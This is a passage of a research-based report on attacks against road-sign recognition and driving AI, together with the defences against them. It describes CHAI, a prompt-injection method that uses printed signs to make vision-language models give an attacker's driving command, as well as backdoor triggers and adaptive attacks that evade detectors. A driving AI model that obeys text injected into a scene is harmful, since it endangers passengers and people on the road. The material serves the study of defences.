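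Radar and lidar help more against false obstacles than against false signs. Mobileye describes a system that decides whether to brake by majority vote among camera, radar and lidar. The vote could prevent braking for a projected image of a pedestrian, which has no depth, but it couldn't correct a false speed limit because only the camera can read the sign.

A map is a better check on signs. Mobileye told Ismail that its system gives less weight to a sign that seems new and that other cars haven't followed. But many cars may not have this protection. Wang and colleagues searched manuals and websites for the 13 brands with confirmed sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any data source besides the camera. The altered signs in their test stood on a roof that no map covers, so the cars resisted most attacks without a map.

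An attentive driver using driver assistance can still read and obey most altered signs, even if the dashboard shows the wrong one. A false sign that triggers sudden braking is more dangerous, because the driver behind may not react in time. Steve Povolny of McAfee told Fortune (2020) that it was "quite improbable" that anyone would use such an attack before cars were truly autonomous. Driverless taxis now operate in several US cities, so his assessment is partly out of date.

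None of these researchers and journalists describes a crash caused by someone altering a sign to fool a car. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because they did not search accident records. Investigators might also overlook such a case, especially if it involved a projector or a hacked billboard, which, unlike tape on a sign, leaves no trace at the scene.

A simpler attack is to remove a stop sign with a spanner. This works on human drivers as well as on cars without a map, and it requires no knowledge of the software. In 1996 three teenagers died in Florida at a junction where the stop sign was down. A jury convicted three young people of manslaughter for removing it, but an appeals court later overturned the convictions. To make cars brake for no reason, an attacker can put up an ordinary 5 km/h sign instead of a disguised picture.

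The main advantage of altering a sign is that people notice nothing wrong, so nobody reports it and human drivers still obey it. The infrared display of Kühr and colleagues could target a single car, but it works only at dawn or at night, and they tested it on research models rather than a production car. Removing a sign is an easier and more reliable way to cause a crash, but altering it makes more sense for an attacker who wants to harm only automated cars or to go unnoticed.

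## What changes when a vision-language model reads the signs?

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. It can read any words the camera picks up, so a car driven by such a model may treat a sign as an instruction even if it isn't a traffic sign. An attacker can then use legible words instead of a computed pattern. In an experiment called CHAI, signs made GPT-4o choose the attacker's driving action in 81.8 per cent of cases. The researchers tested a general-purpose model on recorded street scenes and did not attack a production car.

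### From naming a sign to acting on it

The sign classifiers described earlier choose from a fixed list, such as 17 types of US sign. If one of them receives a picture of a handwritten notice, the worst it can do is mistake the notice for one of those 17 signs. A vision-language model has no such list. In simplified form, it computes

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)).

Here I is the camera image and p is the prompt, the engineers' written instructions to the model. The encoder f_v turns the image into lists of numbers, f_t does the same for the prompt, and the language model f_l combines the two and writes the answer y. Words on a sign and words in the prompt therefore enter the same calculation, and nothing in the image proves that a sign comes from a road authority.

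The research system DriveLM makes driving decisions by asking a vision-language model a series of questions. It gives the model six camera images, three facing forward and three facing back, and asks what is there, what will happen next and what the car should do. A sign can influence every answer, including the final one, which is a command such as "brake" or "turn left".

The ability to read is also one reason to use these models. A car may come across a closed road marked only by a handwritten board, or a worker directing traffic with a sign, and no training set covers every such case. But text can override the other visual evidence in a scene. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 models by 26 per cent on average.

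### Which companies use these models

Waymo uses a vision-language model as part of a larger system. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower "Driving VLM" that interprets rare and complicated scenes from camera images. Waymo trained the Driving VLM using Google's Gemini, then trained it further on its own driving data. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

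NVIDIA sells carmakers a driving system called DRIVE AV. It includes Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model, which outputs a planned motion as well as text. NVIDIA says the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses DRIVE AV, with an end-to-end AI system for the core driving, but this doesn't prove that Alpamayo runs in that car. The latest version of Alpamayo, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters, and developers can condense it into smaller models for use in vehicles, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*.

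In March 2026, the Chinese supplier DeepRoute.ai presented a 40-billion-parameter vision-language-action model. Its press release, *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026), describes using the model to drive, analyze recorded drives and critique planned paths. The company had by then delivered driving systems for more than 250,000 cars, but that figure covers its systems in general and isn't a count of cars that run this model.

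General-purpose models are much further from being ready for the road. In *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude*, Walford (2026) describes an experiment in which several of these models drove a Toyota Corolla through a cone course in a car park, with the car moving in short lurches.

### How CHAI chooses the words and the colours

Luis Burbano and colleagues at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University designed CHAI to find signs that make a model give a particular command. CHAI is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. Before CHAI, such attacks had been seen as purely digital, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026).

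The attacker in *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) doesn't know the model's internals, but knows its prompt and can send it test images. In the first of the search's two stages, a second language model proposes short phrases. A program pastes each phrase into several images in plain, high-contrast colours, records whether the target model gives the desired command, and returns the result to the second model so that it can improve its next proposal. This stage produces a short list of promising phrases.

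The second stage chooses a phrase from the list and colours for the letters and background. At first, every combination is equally likely. The program tries a sample, keeps the combinations that work in the most images, and makes similar ones more likely in the next round. For example, if eight of the ten best signs in a round share a phrase, the program will pick that phrase more often. Because one sign has to work in many images, the attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the camera will see.

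Burbano and colleagues tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. In the driving task, DriveLM's questions accompanied street scenes from the nuScenes dataset, with the sign added digitally. In the other two, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing or find a particular police car. An attack counted as a success only if the model gave exactly the answer the attacker wanted. The table shows the success rates in per cent:

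| Task | Model | No attack | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.2 | 55.7 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| Driving | InternVL | 29.4 | 47.7 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0 | 6.3 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 15.5 | 26.5 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| Finding a police car | GPT-4o | 0 | 77.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Finding a police car | InternVL | 14.5 | 42.5 | 92.5 | 66.5 |

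The "no attack" column is necessary because these models can answer the same question differently each time, and sometimes give the attacker's answer by chance. This makes little difference for GPT-4o, but InternVL gave the attacker's answer in 33.1 per cent of the new driving images without a sign and 51.3 per cent with one. Both figures have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the sign's effect on InternVL in new driving scenes is uncertain. All three tasks together used only a little over a hundred images.

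SceneTAP, the comparison attack, also writes misleading text into a scene. It designs a sign for one known image and doesn't revise the sign if it fails, whereas CHAI learns from repeated attempts. That probably explains part of CHAI's lead. SceneTAP was also built to make models misread a scene, so Burbano and colleagues had to adapt it to driving commands.

Tailoring CHAI to a single image made it more effective on that image but less effective on others. In the drone landing task, signs designed for one image each succeeded in 84.4 per cent of those images but only 48.4 per cent of new ones. Computed pixel patterns did much worse than words. On a third model, LLaVA, a pattern covering 5.5 per cent of the picture succeeded in 10 per cent of landing tests, and one covering 64 per cent succeeded in only 40 per cent.

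### Do the words matter more than the colours?

To separate the two effects, Burbano and colleagues repeated the tests with only one stage of the search. These are the success rates for GPT-4o, with the driving task limited to cases in which the attacker wanted the car to proceed:

| Task | Colours optimised, words not | Words from the list, plain colours | Both optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |
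| Drone landing | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |

Burbano and colleagues conclude that the words matter more than the colours. This is clearest for the police car, where the best colours achieved nothing with the wrong words. But for the drone, optimising the colours as well as the words nearly tripled the success rate. In one driving scene, GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians when the sign was in one pair of colours, but drove on when the same word appeared in another pair.

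The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Passers-by who can't read a foreign-language sign may pay less attention to it, while the model can still read it. These were individual examples, so they don't show whether any language is more effective than English. In another example, GPT-4o followed the attacker's sign although a real stop sign was also in view.

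### The trials with a small robot car

Burbano and colleagues then printed their signs and tested them on a miniature car with a front camera. A second robot vehicle blocked the car's path, so the correct command was to stop. They placed the sign, which was meant to make the model output a command to drive forward, either on that vehicle or beside the route.

GPT-4o gave the wrong command in 87.8 per cent of cases when the sign was on the other vehicle and 92.5 per cent when it was at the side, compared with 4.3 per cent without a sign. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4 per cent to 54.3 and 42.1 per cent respectively. These rates measure wrong commands rather than collisions, because the researchers calculated them from photographs taken in different positions and lighting. For the comparison without an attack, the researchers removed both the signs and the objects that carried them, so a blank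 sign would have been a better control.

GPT-4o's explanations show that it had detected the danger. In one case, it identified the vehicle ahead and output a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still ordered the car forward because it treated the sign as evidence that the way was safe. Better object detection wouldn't have prevented this mistake.

However, a model's explanation isn't always a reliable guide to its actions. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) describes an attack that changes the planned motion without changing a word of the written explanation.

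### How much this says about real cars

In the driving test, each decision was based on a single moment, so the success rates don't show how often a sign would fool a car over a whole approach. Burbano and colleagues came closest to a whole trial in a drone simulation, where a sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92 per cent of flights. A drone choosing between two roofs has less information that could contradict the sign than a car with lidar and a map.

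The two models had no special training for driving. Waymo and NVIDIA train theirs on driving data, which might teach a model to ignore irrelevant text, but Burbano and colleagues point out that such training doesn't by itself protect against attacks. An attacker would also find it harder to obtain a company's prompt and to run thousands of test images through its private model.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and later ones can fail differently. Chang, Xue and colleagues tested seven models on tasks such as editing a photograph that contained written instructions. In one of their comparisons, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions, but it followed only 3.7 per cent of the helpful ones, such as a notice forbidding changes. A car that ignored written warnings in the same way would disregard real signs as well as false ones.

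### Other ways to attack a driving model

Text on a sign can do harm without giving a command. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a search for text that makes a model reason longer than necessary, which would delay a car's reaction.

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. The triggers in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combine graffiti in the scene with text in another language. The altered model scored slightly better than the baseline on normal tasks, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

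Text can also reach the model through an app, a voice command or the navigation system. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), one short sentence inserted into the prompt could make a driving model abandon its task. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacks vision-language-action models for driving with garbled text that keeps its original meaning. A simple program that removes odd characters and corrects spelling before the text reaches the model greatly reduced the attacks' success, but it wouldn't stop a correctly spelled command on a sign.

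### Filtering text and judging it

The simplest defence against false signs is to remove all text from the image, but a car needs to read stop signs and notices about closed roads. Accepting only signs from a list of known ones could also make the car ignore legitimate signs. In conference slides, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) point out that not all signs stay in one place and that it is hard to tell which are legitimate.

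In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that their filter blocked every helpful instruction as well as every misleading one in the image-editing tests with GPT-4o.

They propose separating observation from judgement instead. One call to the model lists all the text and symbols in the image. A second compares them with the user's request and a set of safety rules to classify them as helpful or misleading. A third plans the action accordingly. Across seven kinds of misleading text, this cut the attacks' success rate from 5–29 per cent to 1–5 per cent, while the model followed 81–100 per cent of the helpful instructions.

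Both steps are necessary. When Chang and colleagues used only the first, listing the text, Google's Gemini followed misleading text in 36.0 per cent of cases, up from 5.5 per cent with no defence. Listing the text evidently drew the model's attention to it without helping the model distinguish reliable text from misleading text.

The evidence for driving consists of examples on edited street scenes. In one, an unprotected model turned because of an arrow on an advertisement, and in another it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. With the defence, it made the right choice both times. However, the defence takes longer because it needs three calls instead of one. If each call took half a second, the car would travel an extra 14 metres at 50 km/h before it could act.

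None of the seven kinds of text was an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Chang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to fool both the observation step and the judgement step, but their main experiments don't test this. Both steps use the same type of model, so one well-chosen text might fool both. Chang and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only small changes to pixel values, and a sign with new words is a much larger change.

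They did partly test an adaptive attack on another defence, JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from an image. Compression reduced the success rate of computed pixel noise from 94.2 to 3.6 per cent, but noise designed to survive compression succeeded in 8.0 per cent of cases. Compression also destroyed nearly all the helpful signals the researchers had encoded as noise, and it would leave large printed letters readable.

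### Checking the planned motion

A car can also check the model's plan before carrying it out. Waymo (2026) describes a separate onboard AI system that monitors every path the driving software proposes. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that one reason not to rely on a single model is that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". NVIDIA runs a conventional safety system alongside its end-to-end driving system.

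Such a check can work without interpreting the sign. If lidar detects a person 10 metres ahead, the check can reject any path through that point. It would probably have stopped the robot car from driving into the vehicle in front of it. Burbano and colleagues measured the model's commands without such a check, so their success rates may overstate the danger to a car that has one.

A collision check is less useful when the attacker wants the vehicle to do something that looks safe. A false sign could send a robotaxi down the wrong street or make it stop at an empty junction without hitting anything. To reject those plans, the check would need the route and the traffic rules, and it would also have to read the signs for temporary rules.

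## Which defences against altered signs hold up?

Adversarial training and certified defences have the best evidence behind them. The first trains a model on attacked images, and in one large test it stopped most sticker attacks of moderate size. The second includes a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer on a given image. Most of this evidence concerns objects that an attacker hides or disguises, not false signs. Many other defences failed as soon as attackers took them into account.

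### Why the attacker has to know the defence

Blurring every camera image slightly before the model processes it may defeat stickers that used to work, because the blur destroys their fine detail. But an attacker who knows about the blur can mount an adaptive attack by including it in the simulated views and searching for a new pattern that survives it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that every proposal for a defence must include an attempt at an adaptive attack.

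Testing a defence against adaptive attacks doesn't always reveal its weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got around all of them. Almost all the developers had already tested their defences against adaptive attacks, but often by reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. Most of the thirteen added no robustness.

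The successful attacks were mostly simpler than the ones the developers had tried. If a defence raises an alarm when a score c(x) is high, the attacker can add that score to the search from the previous sections and minimise

L(f(x + δ), y*) + μ × c(x + δ),

where μ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. Another method works against alarms that look for odd features inside the network. The attacker takes an ordinary picture of a speed limit sign and alters the stop sign until the network's internal features match those of that picture, which leaves little for the alarm to find.

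One of the thirteen defences made the network's output jump at the slightest change to the input, so an attacker could no longer use the gradient to find a harmful change. Such changes still exist, and an attacker can work out their direction by trying many slightly different images and comparing the scores.

The failure of the thirteen defences shows that a high score against old attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. It doesn't prove that defences for road signs fail too, because the thirteen mostly protected general image classifiers from faint changes to pixels. Pavlitska and colleagues found that LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the standard test models for signs, are unusually easy to fool. A defence that protects these models may add little to a more robust network.

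### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

S is again the set of changes available to the attacker. The inner part is an attack, and the outer part is normal training on the altered images. For each batch of images, the program takes several gradient steps to find a harmful change, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway. With five steps per image, training takes roughly six times as much computation as normal. The program can't find the true maximum, so the model only learns to resist the changes that this search finds.

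The weighted-sum model from earlier shows why adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy. A change of 0.02 per value lowered a stop sign's score from 3 to just below 0, so the model classified it as a speed limit sign. Suppose adversarial training leaves a model that uses only the 400 most reliable values, with weights of ±0.1, and gives the clean sign a score of 2. The same attack now lowers the score by only 0.8, so the model still classifies it as a stop sign. But if a branch hides the part of the sign with those 400 values, the new model has no other values to use, while the old one might have recognised the sign from many weaker clues.

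Madry and colleagues, who made this form of training popular in 2017, measured its effect on accuracy using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy on clean images fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. Under a strong attack that faintly changed every pixel, accuracy rose from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent, but most attacks still succeeded.

Adversarial training gives weak protection if the attack used in training is weak. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the training attack had failed to find the harmful changes. A model that resists the changes it was trained on can also still fail against others, such as a larger sticker or a shadow.

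### Patches on 14,651 real signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of adversarial training on road signs, in *REAP*. For each of 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world, they worked out how a patch stuck on it would look from the camera's angle and in that light. A program can then put any pattern on any of the signs. To check that the results were realistic, they photographed 44 signs with and without a real patch and compared the real patches with the computed ones.

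The attacker in this test knows the detector completely but has to use one pattern for all signs of a type, designed on five photographs. The researchers tried three detectors, the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-stage YOLOF and the transformer-based DINO, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. The table gives the share of signs that each detector missed or misread:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, ordinary / adversarial | YOLOF, ordinary / adversarial | DINO, ordinary / adversarial |
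|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% / 3.1% | 18.5% / 21.0% | 14.1% / 9.4% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4% / 3.8% | 33.7% / 22.5% | 32.0% / 1.8% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4% / 6.1% | 42.7% / 27.1% | 35.4% / 1.2% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0% / 13.9% | 72.8% / 57.7% | 62.8% / 3.6% |

On a stop sign 36 inches wide, the patches cover about 9, 19 and 37 per cent of the surface. With adversarial training, the smallest patch did almost no harm, but the largest still made YOLOF miss more than half of the signs. In an easier version of the benchmark, which sorts signs only by shape and size, the largest patches made the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN miss 54 per cent of the signs it would otherwise have found, and YOLOF 64 per cent.

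Oddly, after adversarial training DINO missed fewer signs with a patch than without one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the patches used in training. Perhaps it had learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. If so, an attacker might make it detect a nonexistent sign by sticking such a patch on a wall, but the benchmark doesn't test such attacks.

The researchers also looked for stronger attacks. When they designed a separate 10-inch patch for each sign, in the easier version, the success rate against the trained detectors rose from 5 to 16 per cent for Faster R-CNN, from 18 to 28 per cent for YOLOF and from 0.1 to 2.7 per cent for DINO. They call their good result tentative and ask for more research before anyone relies on it, which seems right because all the attacks came from the same family of methods.

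The drop in detection performance in clear conditions is also uncertain. The paper's conclusion reports a drop of about 5 points of average precision (AP), but its detailed results for the main benchmark show no drop for any detector. The 5-point figure may be left over from an earlier version of the paper, which contained only the easier benchmark.

Testing only on artificial signs would have made the attacks look much more effective. The 10-inch patch succeeded against the undefended Faster R-CNN in 73 per cent of cases on a synthetic sign pasted into photographs, compared with 39 per cent on real signs. Lighting accounted for much of the difference. When the researchers did not adjust the patches for lighting, the patches looked brighter than the signs around them, and attack success rose by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF.

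### How masks can prove that a patch is harmless

Covering the attacker's patch with a grey square would stop it from having any effect, but nobody knows where the patch is. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solve this for classifiers by covering every part of the image in turn and comparing the predictions. They assume only that there is one patch and that it is no larger than a chosen size, so it can have any content and be anywhere in the image.

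Take an "image" of six pixels in a row and a patch of at most two neighbouring pixels. Three masks are enough: A covers pixels 1 to 3, B covers 3 to 5, and C covers 4 to 6. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. Suppose the image shows a stop sign and the attacker has changed pixels 5 and 6. The software goes through these steps:

1. It classifies the image under each mask. A and B leave part of the patch visible and give "speed limit 45". C hides the patch and gives "stop".
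2. The answers differ, so it examines the minority answer. It keeps mask C in place and adds each of the masks again. The patch stays hidden throughout, so every answer is "stop".
3. Since these answers all agree, it returns "stop", although the majority in the first round was wrong.

The attacker might instead try to produce a false minority, for example by making the software read the sign as "yield" under mask B. The software then keeps B and adds the other masks. Adding C hides the patch and changes the answer to "stop". Because this disagrees with the answer under B alone, the software discards "yield".

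The proof requires only that the classifier be right under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. Engineers can check this on a clean, labelled image. If the condition holds, none of the three ways the software can finish gives a wrong answer, whatever the patch.

If all the first-round answers agree, they are all correct. One of the masks hides the patch, and the image under that mask is the same as the clean image with that mask on it, so the answer for that image is correct and the others match it.

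The defence may also accept a minority answer if every second-round answer agrees with it. One of the second-round masks hides the patch, and the condition guarantees that the answer under that pair of masks is correct. A wrong answer therefore can't get unanimous agreement.

Finally, the software may reject every minority answer and return the majority answer, which must then be right. If it were wrong, the right answer, from the mask that hides the patch, would be in the minority. The second round for that mask would contain only clean pairs, all giving the right answer, so the software would already have returned it.

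Xiang and colleagues use 36 masks. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, or 2 per cent of the area, each mask is 64 pixels wide. Certifying one image means checking 666 different pairs of masks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their best classifier was right on 83.9 per cent of clean images, against 84.8 per cent without the defence. It was certifiably right on 62.1 per cent, while the best earlier method had managed 26.0 per cent. With only ten classes, which is closer to the number of sign types that matter most to a car, it was right on 99.6 per cent of clean images and certifiably right on 96.4 per cent.

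These are lower limits that hold for any attack within the assumptions, including attacks not yet devised. However, they apply to labelled test images. On the road, the software doesn't have the true label and can't determine whether the sign in front of it is one of the certified ones.

None of the image collections consists of road signs, and the patches are small compared with those used in sign attacks. In a picture cropped tightly to a 36-inch stop sign, 2 per cent of the area is a square about 5 inches wide. The smallest patch in *REAP* would be roughly 64 pixels wide, and at that size the certified share on ImageNet falls to 46.1 per cent. The certified share is 63.2 per cent for a single patch of 2 per cent and 45.8 per cent for two patches of 1 per cent each, on a sample of 500 images.

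Two masks side by side can cover the first digit of a 35 speed limit sign, and then no classifier can distinguish it from an 85 sign. Such a sign will often fail certification. The failure is warranted because a patch on that digit can make the sign look like a genuine one with a different limit, much as McAfee's piece of tape did.

The defence is also slow. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 9 metres in that time. With fewer masks, it took 79 milliseconds, but the certified share dropped to 44.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that a car could run the masked images in parallel or check only some frames.

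### Masks for whole street scenes

PatchCleanser needs a picture that shows the sign, so it can't help if the detector misses the sign. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first defence with a proof against patches that hide objects from a detector. A robust classifier scans the scene for places that seem to contain an object, and the system raises an alert if the ordinary detector has not drawn a box there. Even when the patch filled just 1 per cent of the image and was far from the object, the guarantee covered only about 30 per cent of objects in one standard collection of photographs and 10 per cent in another.

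*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certified two to six times as many objects and lost only about 1 per cent of the detector's normal performance. The system draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse. A line that doesn't touch the patch leaves one half without it, and if that half contains enough of the object, the detector finds the object. The system then merges the boxes that belong to the same object. It does this without estimating the patch's size, but the proof for a given image applies only to a stated size.

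Distant road signs are a hard case for this method. If the lines are 64 pixels apart and a stop sign is 30 pixels wide, the sign can easily lie between two lines, so that every half contains either the whole sign or none of it. Any half that shows the sign then also shows a sticker placed on it, so the proof can't cover that sign. More lines would help, but each adds two more runs of the detector. The guarantee is also modest, because a box with the right label counts even if it covers only part of the object.

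The method doesn't address false signs. Because it keeps boxes that appear in only some of the halves, it may give an attacker more chances to make the car report a sign that isn't there. Cars that store a sign once they detect it would be particularly exposed.

Later research has extended the proofs to other tasks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) applies them to models that name every kind of object in a picture without locating the objects. It builds on PatchCleanser, published four years earlier, and still calls it the best certified defence for pictures with a single label.

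### Tampering outside the proof

An attacker can break the proof's assumptions by choosing a change it does not cover. The posters and faint patterns in the 2017 and 2018 experiments covered the entire sign, and a mask large enough to hide them would hide the sign as well. A shadow, a projected image or infrared light can also reach most of the sign's surface.

*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that places a pattern in a band around the edge of the sign, where drivers rarely look, and leaves the number or symbol untouched. It reports success rates of up to 90 per cent against sign classifiers, and includes tests of printed versions from various distances and angles. A square mask large enough to cover the band would also hide the rest of the sign. Engineers could add a ring-shaped mask, which leaves the symbol visible, and PatchCleanser's proof would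 then include this attack. But they would have to anticipate the shape, and every new shape adds more pairs of masks under which the classifier must be right.

Attackers can also scatter a pattern over several places. In 2024, He and colleagues did this with DorPatch, which they designed to work even when masks hide parts of it. It evaded PatchCleanser, and some of the wrong answers even passed the certification check, which is meant for clean images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes an earlier attack, the Shadow Attack, that got around certified defences against small pixel changes. Its changes are larger than the proof covers but so smooth that the picture still looks natural.

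### Searching the image for suspicious patches

Other defences try to recognise the attack and remove it. Ma and colleagues tested several of them against the disguised false signs that had fooled two production cars. They started with simple filters that need no new training, such as JPEG compression, blur and added noise. At high strength, most of the filters stopped some of the false signs but let others through.

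They then tried three programs that locate suspicious patches. The attack still succeeded in 83 per cent of cases with NAPGuard, about the same as against an undefended detector in their digital tests. It succeeded in 58 per cent of cases with SAC and 44 per cent with NutNet. NutNet's better result is of no practical use, because the detector found only 4 per cent of genuine signs with it, compared with 97 per cent with NAPGuard.

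These false signs got past the programs because they look like ordinary logos or street art, while the programs search for the unnatural patterns of older attacks. The signs were not adaptive attacks, so an attacker who designed a picture specifically against NutNet might do better than 44 per cent.

A fourth defence, ContraNet, checks whether the meaning of an image fits the features that led to the model's answer. It caught the false signs without text but missed those with text, even text that people might not be able to read. Ma and colleagues consider this a promising direction. In another experiment, they made false stop signs that each lacked one feature. When the word "STOP" was missing, only 19 per cent of people's answers identified a stop sign, but the detector did so in 82 per cent of images. If a detector required the word, an attacker would have to print it, and people would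 be more likely to notice the false sign. This requirement wouldn't protect a model that acts on any text it reads, which needs the separate defences described in the previous section.

### Checking the sign against other evidence

A car can also check whether its sign detector's results are plausible, without changing the detector. The least demanding check compares results across frames. A real sign doesn't change its type as the car approaches, so a result that switches from "stop" to "speed limit 45" and back is suspicious. This catches attacks that work only at some distances. It is useless against a pattern that hides the sign during the whole approach, as in the 2018 drive-by test, because the results are then consistent.

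Consistency checks need adaptive tests, like any other defence. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated included a speech recognition check that compared the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. They looked for a change to the recording that made both transcripts wrong in the same way.

The sign's size and position give further clues. Rearranging the earlier formula for a sign's size in the image, s = FL/D, gives its real width, L = sD/F. If the focal length F is 2,000 pixels, the lidar measures a distance D of 20 metres and the sign's width s in the image is 60 pixels, its real width is 60 centimetres. A stop sign printed on a T-shirt or covering a whole building wall would fail this test. But the posters that fooled the two production cars would pass, because they were almost exactly 60 centimetres wide, as is a small American stop sign.

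Nassi and colleagues, who carried out the phantom attacks, built a more thorough check that uses only the camera. Four small networks assess a detected object's light, surroundings, surface and apparent depth, and a fifth model combines their outputs. The check detected 99.4 per cent of projected or displayed fakes without rejecting any real object in the test. They also tested it against adversarial attacks. However, the check targets images made of light, so it may miss a printed poster on a pole, which has a normal surface and reflects light like a real sign.

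Even a very low false-alarm rate matters, because genuine signs are much more common than altered ones. A check that raises no false alarms on 3,000 genuine signs could still have a true false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. If a check has that rate and catches every altered sign, and one sign in a million is altered, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for each correct one. The car can't brake hard or ignore the sign at every alarm, so it has to react mildly, for example by slowing down a little and checking the sign again.

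Lidar helps most when the camera has missed a sign. Road signs have a coating that sends light straight back to its source, so they usually stand out in lidar data as bright, flat plates. If lidar detects such a plate beside a junction and the camera detects no sign there, that mismatch is a reason to drive more cautiously.

A car can use a map to identify a sign that its camera has missed, but only if the map is up to date. If the road authority removes a stop sign and nobody updates the map, the car will stop for no reason, and the driver behind may not expect it.

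The opposite case, where the camera reads a sign that the map doesn't contain, is harder. If one sign in 1,000 is new or temporary and one in a million is fake, then about 1,000 of every 1,001 unmapped signs are genuine. A car that ignored them would drive through roadworks at full speed. Mobileye's idea of checking whether other cars have followed the sign helps once some traffic has passed, but the first car at a new roadworks site has no earlier traffic to compare with.

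For speed limits, the car could follow the lower of the sign's value and the map's. This would have stopped the attack that turned 35 into 85. It also handles a genuine temporary limit correctly, and with an outdated map the worst result is that the car drives too slowly for a while. It gives no protection from a false limit of 5 km/h on a fast road, but the software could reject such an extreme value or reduce speed gradually until it has more evidence. How often these rules would be wrong on real roads depends on how quickly map providers record changes, and measuring this would require data from a large fleet.

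### What the cybersecurity rules ask of carmakers

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling cars in the countries that apply it. A carmaker must have a certified process for managing cyber risks, assess the risks for each type of vehicle, test its protections and watch for attacks after the cars are on the road. It must report its findings to the authority at least once a year. The regulation has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, but the United States doesn't use the UN's approval system.

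It is unclear whether the regulation covers stickers on road signs. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and an altered sign leaves every component untouched. An annex lists examples of threats, including false messages sent to the car and manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, for which the example is a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The list doesn't mention road signs, though a sticker that misleads a camera has a similar effect. A careful manufacturer would include altered signs in its risk assessment, and an authority could ask a manufacturer that left them out to explain why.

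The standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to make such an assessment. Engineers list what could go wrong, rate the possible harm, and estimate how feasible the attack is from factors such as the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge it requires. They then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. The result for an altered sign depends heavily on the attack they consider. A computed pattern takes expertise and some knowledge of the detector, whereas anyone can apply black tape. The harm also differs between a car that only displays the speed limit and a robotaxi that obeys it.

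Neither document sets a maximum attack success rate or requires tests with altered signs, let alone tests with adaptive attacks. ISO 21448 covers failures that occur when nothing is broken, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. A stop sign with accidental damage therefore clearly falls under it, but the same sign with deliberate stickers may not, even though the vehicle has to recognise both.

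## Does protection against one problem help with the other?

Training a model to resist small adversarial changes can make it worse in fog. In one test on small photographs, accuracy in the heaviest fog was 77 per cent after ordinary training and 44 per cent after adversarial training. Training on a varied mix of altered images gave better results in fog, and a similar method helped a little against attacks. Researchers have hardly tested tampered signs in fog, so predictions rest mostly on calculation. Radar can't read signs, but a map can supply a known sign when the real one is obscured by fog or has been tampered with.

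### Why hardening a model can hurt in fog

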